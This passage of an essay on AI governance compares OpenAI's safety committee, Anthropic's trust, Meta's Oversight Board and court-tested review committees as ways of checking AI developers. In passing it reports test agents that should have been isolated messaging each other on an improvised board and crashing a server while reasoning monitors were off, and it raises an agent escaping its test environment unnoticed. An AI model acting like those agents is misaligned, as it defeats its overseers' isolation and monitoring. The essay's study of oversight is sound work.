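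The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes comes last in Gyges's ranking, but it should probably come first on the question of independence. Even if METR moved out of Constellation, paid for its tokens and had an accounting firm publicly examine its conflicts, as Gyges recommends, Anthropic would still decide whether METR came back the following year. It would have the same power over any replacement.

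## Standing committees and trusts within the company

METR can examine Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, but a committee of the board of directors doesn't need permission because it is part of the body that governs the company. A board hires and dismisses the chief executive and can delegate some of its work to a few of its members. Most large companies have an audit committee that checks the accounts, and a safety committee can similarly review decisions such as whether to release a model.

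The board chooses the committee's members from among its own directors, writes the committee's mandate, and can usually change both. Some committees can only make recommendations to the full board, while others can overrule the chief executive. The members work part-time and get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to check. A committee can therefore be only slightly more independent than the board that appoints it, unless someone outside the company fixes its membership or powers.

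### OpenAI's committee from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in November 2023 its board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board. He regained a board seat after an outside review of the dismissal.

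The new board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Its nine original members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, including the heads of security and safety systems (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine therefore worked for the company whose decisions they were to examine. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days. Bajwa and Sriram reported for Reuters that earlier that month OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems to their intended objectives.

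In September 2024, at the end of its review, the committee became what OpenAI called an independent board oversight committee. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He had joined the board and the committee while Altman was still a member. Altman later left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

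OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also said that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern. It would also approve a new framework setting the criteria for launching models. It had already reviewed the criteria and test results for the o1 model.

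OpenAI could have taken these powers back at any time until 2025, when they became part of an agreement with Delaware and California. The company wanted to restructure, and had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The two states' attorneys general, who supervise charities, agreed not to object on the condition that the nonprofit stayed in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter.

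The committee stayed with the Foundation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. It could therefore act on a danger that those thresholds do not cover.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum also bars the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board, although he may attend all its meetings. The company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence,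 meaning AI of roughly human ability across most work, benefits all of humanity.

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, with a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

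The OpenAI Foundation announced recusals along with his appointment, but they apply to his government job, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. This protects the government's work by stopping him from using public office to help OpenAI or hold back its competitors.

The announcement mentions no recusal from the committee's own work, but one matter clearly calls for a decision on it. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Christiano is married to one of the lead outside investigators of that attack, as Curi reported. If the committee has to choose between OpenAI's account and the outside investigators', Christiano will be judging his spouse's work. He could recuse himself from that question and still take part in the rest of the inquiry.

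Christiano's appointment does not look like an attempt to find a lenient reviewer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but stressed that these numbers were subjective.

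### Ties to management, the company and its revenue

Altman and the senior employees left the committee in 2024, but management still provides most of its information. Altman is also a director of the Foundation, whose board chooses the committee's members. The agreement with California entitles the chair to everything the company regularly sends its own directors, plus anything else they receive about safety. This right is broad if managers keep the company's board informed, but it doesn't cover incidents they don't report to the board.

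The committee would depend less on management if it had its own investigators. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee could still have staff whose work isn't public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in a lawsuit that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony is more troubling than the lack of public evidence, because it suggests that he sees safety mainly as the company's job.

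The California Attorney General secured a promise that the company would provide, without charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so a shortage of staff would be at least partly the board's choice.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement. Only Kolter and Christiano do not. Three of the four members named to the committee in September 2024 are also directors of the company. These three may discuss a launch as part of the company's business plan and then have to decide, as committee members, whether to stop it.

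The charter gives directors the same duty on safety matters in both roles, which removes the legal conflict between them, as OpenAI's defenders can point out. But a director may still think about how much money a delay would cost, and shareholders keep some power over directors who displease them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. The Foundation can also remove directors, and only the Foundation can appoint them. A director removed by shareholders could stay on the Foundation's board and its committee, which limits the shareholders' power.

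In October 2025 the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this deadline gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, which might bias the committee's decisions about releases. Committee members would not gain personally, because the money would go to a charity, but they may believe that a richer Foundation would do more good, which could make them more willing to approve a risky launch. The stake also gives the Foundation some reason for caution, because a serious accident would reduce the value of its shares.

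Some directors have closer business ties. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. This tie matters most for the committee, because delaying a model could affect a product that his company sells. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run the banks Nubank and BNY, which also buy from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide which relationships could compromise a director's judgement.

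Despite these ties, there is some evidence that the committee can delay models. In October 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The following May, Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had often caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no resistance from the company.

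Kolter had an interest in showing that his committee was active, but he made the claim that it had delayed models while testifying in court, and it is specific enough to check against OpenAI's records. Outsiders still do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. His testimony would fit either a two-day delay to finish paperwork or a two-month delay over a dangerous ability.

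### Reviewing its own approvals

A committee that approved a model or safeguard has its own judgement to defend when it reviews an accident that followed. Recusal helps little because the members usually made the decision together. If everyone who took part withdrew, only members who joined later would remain.

The Hugging Face attack raises this problem in a slightly different form, because the models involved were still under test and no release was at stake. The committee's mandate covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so the testing fell within its responsibility. Not For Private Gain sets out the warnings that OpenAI's staff had before the attack:

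- From 12 May 2026, agents that should have been isolated from each other were exchanging messages on an improvised board.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.
- The monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

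Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. If it did, and let the tests continue, its oversight of the investigation includes judging its own inaction. If it did not, it has to find out why managers never told it and why it had no arrangement to ensure that they did. The committee would find it easier to publish that it was never told, because most of the blame would fall on management, but that finding would still show that it was not getting the information it needed.

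The committee could deal with this by having an outside investigator establish what its members knew and when, while the committee examined the engineers' and managers' decisions. Its members would then have less opportunity to protect themselves, and the company would still benefit from directors who know its systems. The investigator would need to be free to publish without the committee's approval, because members could otherwise block findings about themselves.

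OpenAI changed several of its safety practices after the attack, and the committee's part in these changes is also unclear. In August the company paused some training and evaluation of its Astra model while it strengthened security. It then classified Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised in the framework to update it before any model reached that level, but had not done so since April 2025, so it had to work out the safeguards as the need arose. The committee has a stake in this too, because it approves launch rules and a finding that those rules were out of date would reflect badly on the directors who oversaw them.

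Later in September OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work. Jain does not mention the committee in the statement as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee may have insisted on the decision, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Managers may also have held the model back because they expected the committee to object, in which case no record of the committee's actions would show its influence.

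OpenAI could settle many of these questions by publishing documents that already exist. Not For Private Gain asks it to release the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and the contract wording that gives the committee its approval right. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell when it needs the committee's approval. The groups also want to know how the company informed the committee of incidents and what the committee did in response. Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. So far outsiders can verify that the committee exists and has strong powers, but little about how it uses them.

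### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints members of the company's board and does not review incidents. Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. Caputo (2024) explains in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that lawyers and law professors designed the trust to keep the company to its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust's power was to grow until it could determine the company's direction.

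The trust therefore appoints directors but is not a review body. Anthropic once promised in its policy to notify the trust of certain deployment decisions, but this is much less than a mandate to examine records, question staff and report on what went wrong. If Anthropic had a serious accident, the trust could replace directors who had handled it badly, but someone else would first have to establish the facts.

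Because of this distance from daily decisions, the trust has no model approvals of its own to defend. It might be a better choice than the board to appoint an investigating panel, because its members do not profit from Anthropic's success and did not supervise the work that failed. They would still have some reason to be gentle with the directors they had chosen. OpenAI's Foundation has more direct power, since its committee can stop a release, but it has a large stake in the company, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

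Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom Caputo quotes, doubts that either arrangement can control the profit motive. He argues that an internal safety body will not survive unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. Even that may not be enough. In 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff or the investors accept the result. The trust has not faced a comparable test. Its power to choose directors would be much weaker if Anthropic's employees were willing to quit together to support a chief executive.

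### Safety teams as independent agencies

Companies also review safety decisions below board level, as DeepMind does with its Institutional Review Committee. Such groups see more of the work than a part-time director can, but their members depend on the company for their jobs. Caputo proposes protecting them the way American law protects independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause, meaning misconduct or a similar failing, not an unwelcome decision. The Federal Reserve funds itself from interest on government securities, so it does not need Congress to approve its budget.

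In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The group decided whether to pass a case to the company's leaders and the board, and could recommend safeguards. The leaders then chose what to do, and the board could overrule them. But the chief executive only had to consult the board when he appointed the group's members, who changed every year. No rule protected them from dismissal. If the testers found a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it relied on information from people he had chosen.

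Caputo proposes that the board ratify appointments to both groups, protect their members from removal, and set aside money for them that does not depend on the company's growth. These changes would also help a board committee, because the people briefing it could report bad news without risking their jobs. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to changing who appoints and pays reviewers, but its auditors came from outside the plants, whereas employees with protected jobs would still have friends in the company and might still own its shares.

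Caputo admits that protected safety teams would slow decisions and use resources that the company could spend on useful products. He also notes that American courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies, partly because they limit the president's ability to act. The legal argument in those cases concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it does not apply to a private company, but the practical argument does. Somebody has to be able to remove a safety official who blocks harmless work out of excessive caution, and a narrow definition of cause for removal would make that difficult.

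Delaware law gives the management of a corporation to its board unless the charter provides otherwise, and directors must use their own judgement in the company's interest. A promise never to dismiss a safety official could conflict with that duty, because the board might later have to keep someone whose judgement it no longer trusted. Caputo's plan partly avoids this conflict by protecting the teams from the chief executive while leaving them under the board's authority, but the protection then lasts only as long as the board supports it.

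Owners and directors can also change the rules. A company's protections are in its charter, bylaws and contracts, which the people they restrain can often amend. An agency's protections are harder to remove because Congress writes them into law, which the president cannot repeal alone. An outside party can make a company's rules harder to change, as it did for OpenAI's committee. The Foundation's board defined the committee's general authority by resolution and may alter it without the consent of California's attorney general, though it must give him advance notice. The committee's power to halt releases is more secure because OpenAI promised in the agreement itself to preserve it, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

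### A committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board-level safety committee. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each of which wrote a public purpose into its governance, and they consider these unusual structures full of conflicts of interest. Under their proposal, a company could not abolish its committee when it became inconvenient, and no competitor could gain an advantage by not having one. The White House Accord of September 2026 also provides for a board committee, but it is voluntary.

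Such a law would guarantee that a committee existed, but its members would still come from the board. According to Fan and Nguyen, venture capital firms usually buy shares in start-ups on condition that they receive board seats, and together these investors often hold most of the votes. A safety committee drawn from such a board could consist entirely of people the investors chose. The law would need to reserve some places for directors without financial ties to the company and specify who appoints them.

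It would also have to address those directors' duties. In an ordinary company, directors owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. A committee member could usually justify delaying a dangerous model as protecting the company from lawsuits and lost customers. That justification is weaker when the model mostly endangers outsiders and the company is unlikely to pay for the harm. OpenAI's charter addresses this by excluding stockholders' interests from safety decisions, and a statute could do the same. Without such a provision, the members would have to review safety without clear permission to put it ahead of stockholders' interests.

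Investors could still replace directors who used the committee's powers too often, unless the law protected their terms as well. Because corporate law in the United States is mostly state law, investors could also avoid Delaware's requirement by reincorporating the company in a state without one. A state could try to prevent this by imposing the duty on every developer that does business there, but American courts generally leave a company's internal governance to the state where it is incorporated. A federal law would avoid the problem because it would apply in every state.

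## Standing panels of outsiders

A company can also submit its decisions to a permanent panel of people who are neither its directors nor its employees. Such a panel can be more independent than a board committee because its members' careers don't depend on the company and, unlike some members of OpenAI's committee, they don't also help govern it.

A standing panel usually has less power than a committee of directors, which shares in the board's authority to run the company. The panel has only the authority and access that the company has granted it in writing, so its power depends largely on how easily the company can withdraw them. Meta's Oversight Board has unusually strong protections against such withdrawal, and its governing documents are public. It rules on social media posts, so it is a model for AI developers rather than one of the bodies under review here.

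### How Meta pays the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board began work in 2020. Meta gives money to a Delaware trust, which owns a limited liability company that signs the members' contracts, pays them and hires their staff. The trust agreement, reproduced in the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), prevents Meta from taking back what it has given. Meta announced a first contribution of $130 million in 2019 and later added $150 million, according to the Oversight Board. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years.

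The protection covers only money already in the trust. The trust's corporate trustee can recommend that Meta contribute more, but Meta can refuse at its "sole and absolute discretion". In spring 2026, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Meta was considering ending its support, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports that Meta then committed another $13 million in May to keep the Board running through 2028. That is less than half of what it had promised for a single year in 2024, although it adds to earlier contributions.

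Meta therefore can't cut off the Board's existing money over a decision it dislikes, but the members know that the Board may not outlast 2028 unless the company funds it again. A ruling about one post is unlikely to decide whether Meta does so, but years of embarrassing criticism might. That gives the members some reason to soften their general tone, even if they judge each case fairly.

### How members join and leave

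Meta and the first co-chairs recruited the original members together. The Board now chooses its own candidates under its published bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025). A committee of members looks for candidates, and the whole Board votes on them. The managers of the limited liability company then have 30 days to accept or reject the Board's choices. Members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of nine years. The managers automatically renew anyone who wants to stay and has done the work in the contract, so members have little reason to please them near the end of a term.

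The managers can dismiss a member only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. But the managers with this power are the trust's individual trustees. Meta appoints them and, around the end of each trustee's term, can direct that trustee to resign without giving a reason.

Meta could use this power to influence the Board's membership, but only slowly. The trustees can't interfere in cases, and they can only vote on candidates the Board proposes. Meta would have to find trustees willing to reject strict candidates and then wait for vacancies. Outsiders would probably notice before the Board changed much.

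The Oversight Board's co-chairs are less protected from removal as co-chairs than as members. They also serve as managers, a change that the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* presents as a way to unite strategy, budget and operations. Under the bylaws, the other managers can remove a co-chair without showing misconduct. A removed co-chair would stay on the Board but lose influence over its budget and urgent cases.

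### Which decisions bind Meta

A user who has lost an appeal within Meta has 15 days to take the case to the Board. Meta can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult. The Board decides which cases to hear, so Meta cannot keep an eligible complaint from it by declining to refer it. A panel of five members normally hears a case. The staff assign them at random where possible, with at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The full Board can comment on the panel's draft and, by majority vote, send the case to a new panel.

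The Board aims to decide within 90 days of announcing a case. It can decide urgent cases within 30 days, but only if Meta requests or agrees to the faster procedure. Meta then has seven days to restore or remove the post, unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, though it judges whether it has the capacity to act on them.

Meta can redact personal information from some decisions before publication but can't change their substance, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report.

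The Board's decisions are binding only on individual posts. When the Board recommends a change to Meta's rules, Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it can decline. Meta can also withhold information that it decides the Board doesn't reasonably need, or that raises legal, privacy or safety concerns. The Board cannot review private messages on WhatsApp and Messenger.

Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the Board's members to take away a power the bylaws have given the Board, but it can rewrite its content policies without their consent. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme and relax its rules on topics including immigration and gender identity. A co-chair of the Board said the news came as a surprise, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*.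 In April, the Board criticised the changes as hasty, but it had no power to reverse them.

*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) records that the Board agreed to advise Meta on the worldwide expansion of Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts. By then Meta had already made its most important decision, to replace fact-checkers with users in the United States.

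### What the Board has achieved

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos (2026) count more than 200 Board decisions and 300 recommendations. According to the Board, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations. Turner reports that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

The adoption rate probably overstates the Board's influence. Its 2024 annual report gave a similar figure, 74 per cent of 317 recommendations, but this included work in progress and work that Meta said it was already doing. Meta might have done the same things without the Board. A clearer notice to users also counts as much towards the percentage as a major policy change.

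Some of the changes helped users directly. Turner reports that Meta followed the Board's guidance on telling people when it restricted their posts after a government complaint. According to Meta's own figures, notification rates rose over a year by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram.

The Board has had less success with AI-generated videos. In September 2026 it ruled on a fake video that ridiculed a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education. According to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, Meta had automatically closed a complaint about it and removed the video only after the Board became involved. Meta has also declined many of the Board's recent recommendations on labelling such material, according to Engadget, and the Board couldn't make it change the system that had let the video spread.

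### Yoshino and Lemos's case for a panel at AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos wrote in response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for legislation and stronger industry self-governance. They agree that legislation is necessary but think it will always lag behind the technology. In their view, AI companies need a panel that can act sooner and should create it before a catastrophe.

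They argue that the company should have to obey the panel's decisions and respond publicly to its other recommendations. The company should not be able to take back the panel's money or punish members for unwelcome rulings, and the panel should control its own membership. Members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. Members should also come from different parts of the world, because AI affects people everywhere.

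The panel also needs standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient. Yoshino and Lemos suggest either commitments the company has already made or outside rules, such as the international human rights law the Oversight Board relies on. Finally, they want the panel to publish its reasons and the company's response. Published reasons let others criticise a ruling and make it harder for the panel to treat similar cases differently.

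In their view, Anthropic meets only part of this test. They call its Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve only one-year terms. Anthropic has also published a "constitution", a set of principles for its AI model Claude, but their colleague Suzanne Nossel has pointed out that it contains no means of enforcement. A panel could fill this gap by ruling on whether particular decisions followed the company's stated principles.

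Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in this argument because they belong to the institution they recommend. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, says that the Board plans to share its lessons with AI developers. Work in a new industry could help the Board survive if Meta stopped paying. Still, Yoshino and Lemos admit that the Board is far from perfect, and their proposals would correct some of its weaknesses.

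The requirement for stable standards is hard to meet. The Oversight Board applies Meta's content policies, which Meta can rewrite, as it did in January 2025. The Board can also appeal to human rights law, which is a firmer standard because lawyers have long debated the limits of free expression. Human rights law offers much less guidance on how closely a developer should monitor an agent during a cyber test. An AI panel would therefore need technical standards as well, and a developer that wrote those standards could weaken them before a difficult case.

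### From posts to technical failures

The Board's authority is narrow even within content moderation. It did not take up Meta's approach to disabling whole accounts until the second half of 2025. An AI panel with similar limits might rule on whether Claude should have answered a particular question but have no say over the release of a model that can attack computer networks. Yoshino and Lemos partly anticipate this problem by asking for a remit that can adapt as the company's challenges change.

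Finding cases would also be harder. A Facebook user usually knows when Meta has removed a post and can appeal. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and nobody outside the company notices, there is no user to complain. The panel would have to rely on the company to report its own failure, unless employees could report it or the panel could inspect the company's incident log. Without one of these routes, even a panel with binding powers and secure funding might never hear about the most serious incidents.

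In October 2026, Meta gave the Board a chance to respond to a technical failure. Meta removed accounts belonging to the "No Kings" movement shortly before the nationwide protests it was organising against President Trump. Meta's spokesman said that an unusual spike, mainly in an account's reading activity, had mistakenly triggered the automated removal. Critics suspected political suppression.

The co-chairs responded in a statement that the Oversight Board (2026) published on 20 October. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that they believed the accounts should have been in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives some accounts extra review before a penalty. They said cross-check would probably have prevented the error, and that it was unclear to them why Meta had not fixed the problem much sooner.

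This criticism was useful and came quickly, but it did not settle whether Meta's explanation was true. Settling that would require someone to examine the enforcement system's records and question the engineers. In an ordinary case, the members can look at the post and the rule it supposedly broke, but in a technical failure they first have to establish what happened, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

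A panel could overcome this by employing technical investigators and securing the right to see logs and interview staff. The Oversight Board can consult outside experts, but those experts would need records that Meta is allowed to withhold in some circumstances. An AI company that copied the Board's structure would therefore need to give its panel much stronger rights to information.

### Three panels that ended early

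Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council failed because of its membership. Google announced the council in March 2019 and closed it a week later, after what Schuett and colleagues describe as strong resistance to some of its members. Much of the anger concerned the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, whom Google employees petitioned the company to remove. Google had chosen the members itself and announced them only once the group was complete, so critics had no chance to object earlier.

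Google also had the power to dissolve the council, but without that power the company would have been left with a panel that many employees already distrusted. Consulting critics before the appointments might have worked better, although it would have given them influence over who could review the company. A panel on politically divisive questions probably can't satisfy everyone, and a company that insists on unanimous approval may end up with members who have never said anything controversial.

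DeepMind Health, the part of the AI company DeepMind that worked with British hospitals, appointed a panel of Independent Reviewers in 2016. Its most visible project was Streams, an app that alerts doctors to patients at risk. The reviewers published reports in 2017 and 2018, and in the second they urged DeepMind Health to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company. In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended.

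The main weakness was the mandate, which attached the panel to a British business unit. DeepMind argued that this arrangement was unlikely to suit a global operation. That was a fair reason to redesign the panel, but oversight lapsed just as Google's role became a more pressing question. A mandate tied to Streams and its data, and binding on any company that took them over, would have let the review continue when Streams changed owners.

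Axon's first AI ethics board failed because the company could ignore it. The board had money and three years of experience with Axon's products, but Axon did not have to consult it before announcing the drones for schools that led most of its members to resign. If Axon had been required to wait for the board's published opinion before announcing a new weapon, the members could have objected first. Axon could still have rejected their advice, but it would have had to do so publicly.

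### Experience and resignation

A standing panel learns from hearing many cases. The co-chairs said in October 2026 that they had repeatedly warned Meta about two kinds of election failure, suppressing political speech and neglecting content that damages elections. A panel formed to examine only the No Kings accounts would have had to rely on other people's work to recognise that pattern. The Oversight Board also keeps its published decisions in a database, so users can cite them and Meta can see how the members are likely to reason.

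Such precedents could make an AI developer's vague duties more specific. If a panel had ruled that managers should stop a test once isolated agents begin to communicate, the managers of the next test could not plausibly claim that they had no warning. Precedents can also preserve mistakes, especially when the technology changes quickly, so a panel has to be willing to abandon its earlier rulings. Long service gives members experience, but it also allows more time for capture by the developer.

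When a company ignores the panel, the members can still resign. Resignations embarrass the company and deprive it of the benefit of the members' reputations, so they hurt most when many well-known members leave together and explain why. At Axon, the resignations added to public criticism of the drones, but the company paused the project at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to the pause.

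Axon then designed a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which it announced in late 2022. Schuett and colleagues note that the council gives feedback on a limited number of products. The departing members could not choose their successors or stop the company from narrowing the next panel's work. They also gave up whatever access they had. Former members of any panel may remain bound by confidentiality, which would prevent them from publishing the evidence that made them leave.

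In February 2025, a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other groups urged the Oversight Board's members to resign together over Meta's policy changes. The coalition thought the members' presence hid the lack of real oversight. The co-chairs answered that the Board would examine the changes and continue to issue binding decisions.

Staying was probably better for users, who would otherwise have been unable to appeal to the Board while Meta looked for new members. Staying would be harder to defend at a company whose panel could only advise, since the members would have less to give up by leaving. They could threaten to resign unless the company answered a specific objection by a set date, but the company would take the threat less seriously each time they didn't carry it out.

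## Panels formed for a single matter

A developer without a standing panel, or with one that has no investigators, has to assemble a review after something goes wrong. Someone has to commission the review, choose the reviewers, decide what they may examine, give them access to records, and control what they publish. In AI, the company under review has made most of these decisions.

American company law has dealt with a similar problem for more than forty years, because directors facing a lawsuit sometimes appoint colleagues to investigate it. The courts of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, allow this but make the company prove that the investigators were independent.

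### Special litigation committees

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually because its directors have allegedly harmed it. Directors normally decide whether their company should sue, but here they would be deciding whether it should sue them. The board can therefore form a special litigation committee of directors who are not accused. The committee investigates the claims and can ask the court to dismiss them.

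The Delaware Supreme Court set the test for such committees in *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981). William Maldonado, a shareholder of the Zapata Corporation, had sued ten of its officers and directors in 1975. Four years later the board appointed two new directors and made them the only members of an investigation committee, which concluded that the suit was harming the company and should end.

Under the test, the company must prove that its committee was independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions after a reasonable investigation. Even then, the judge may apply their own business judgement and let the suit continue. The court added this safeguard because it feared directors judging other directors might think "there but for the grace of God go I". A reviewer from one AI company could feel the same sympathy for engineers at another, even without knowing them.

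*In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) shows how demanding the test can be. Shareholders accused four Oracle directors and executives, including chief executive Larry Ellison, of selling shares when they knew the company would miss its earnings forecast. Oracle's committee consisted of two Stanford professors who had joined the board after the sales. The committee's lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and its 1,110-page report recommended dismissing the suit.

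The judge, Leo Strine, refused because of the professors' ties to the accused through Stanford. One of the four was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee's members. Another was a Stanford alumnus whose family foundation had given the university millions of dollars. Ellison had also given Stanford millions and was publicly considering much larger gifts. The committee had disclosed only some of these ties in its report, and the rest emerged when the shareholders' lawyers questioned its members.

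Both professors had tenure, and nobody showed that a harsh report would have cost them money. Strine still doubted their independence because they would have found it hard to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of their university of insider trading. Delaware judges therefore consider social ties when they assess independence, and a committee can fail the test even if there is nothing wrong with how its members were appointed or paid.

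The committee may still have been right. The suit went ahead, and in 2004 Strine himself ruled for Ellison and Oracle's finance chief, without a trial, because the shareholders had too little evidence. A conflict of interest gives outsiders a reason not to trust a report, but does not show that the report is wrong.

A special litigation committee also has advantages that most reviewers at AI companies lack. The accuser's complaint, which the company did not write, largely determines what the committee has to investigate. Its members are directors, so they have a right to the company's records. The committee also needs a judge's approval. An AI company that commissions a review of its own accident usually needs nobody's approval, so nobody can make it prove that the reviewers were independent.

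### WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal

OpenAI used a similar arrangement after Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. A special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale that December to review what had happened. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board.

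OpenAI announced the end of the review in March 2024 and published only a summary. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI announced his return to the board the same day.

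No court tested this review, because OpenAI was not asking one to dismiss a suit. Taylor and Summers would probably have met part of the Delaware standard, since neither had taken part in firing Altman. But they had joined the board under the same agreement that brought him back, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Concluding that he had to go would have reopened a crisis that their appointment had helped to end. A judge following *Oracle* would have wanted to know how far this affected them, even if neither had any personal tie to Altman.

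The amount of evidence suggests a reasonable investigation, but outsiders cannot tell whether it supports the conclusions. OpenAI's summary does not describe Altman's conduct, so they cannot judge whether it required his removal. OpenAI could have published a fuller account with witnesses' names removed, though it would still have had good reasons to withhold some material, such as legal advice and remarks employees made in confidence.

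### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

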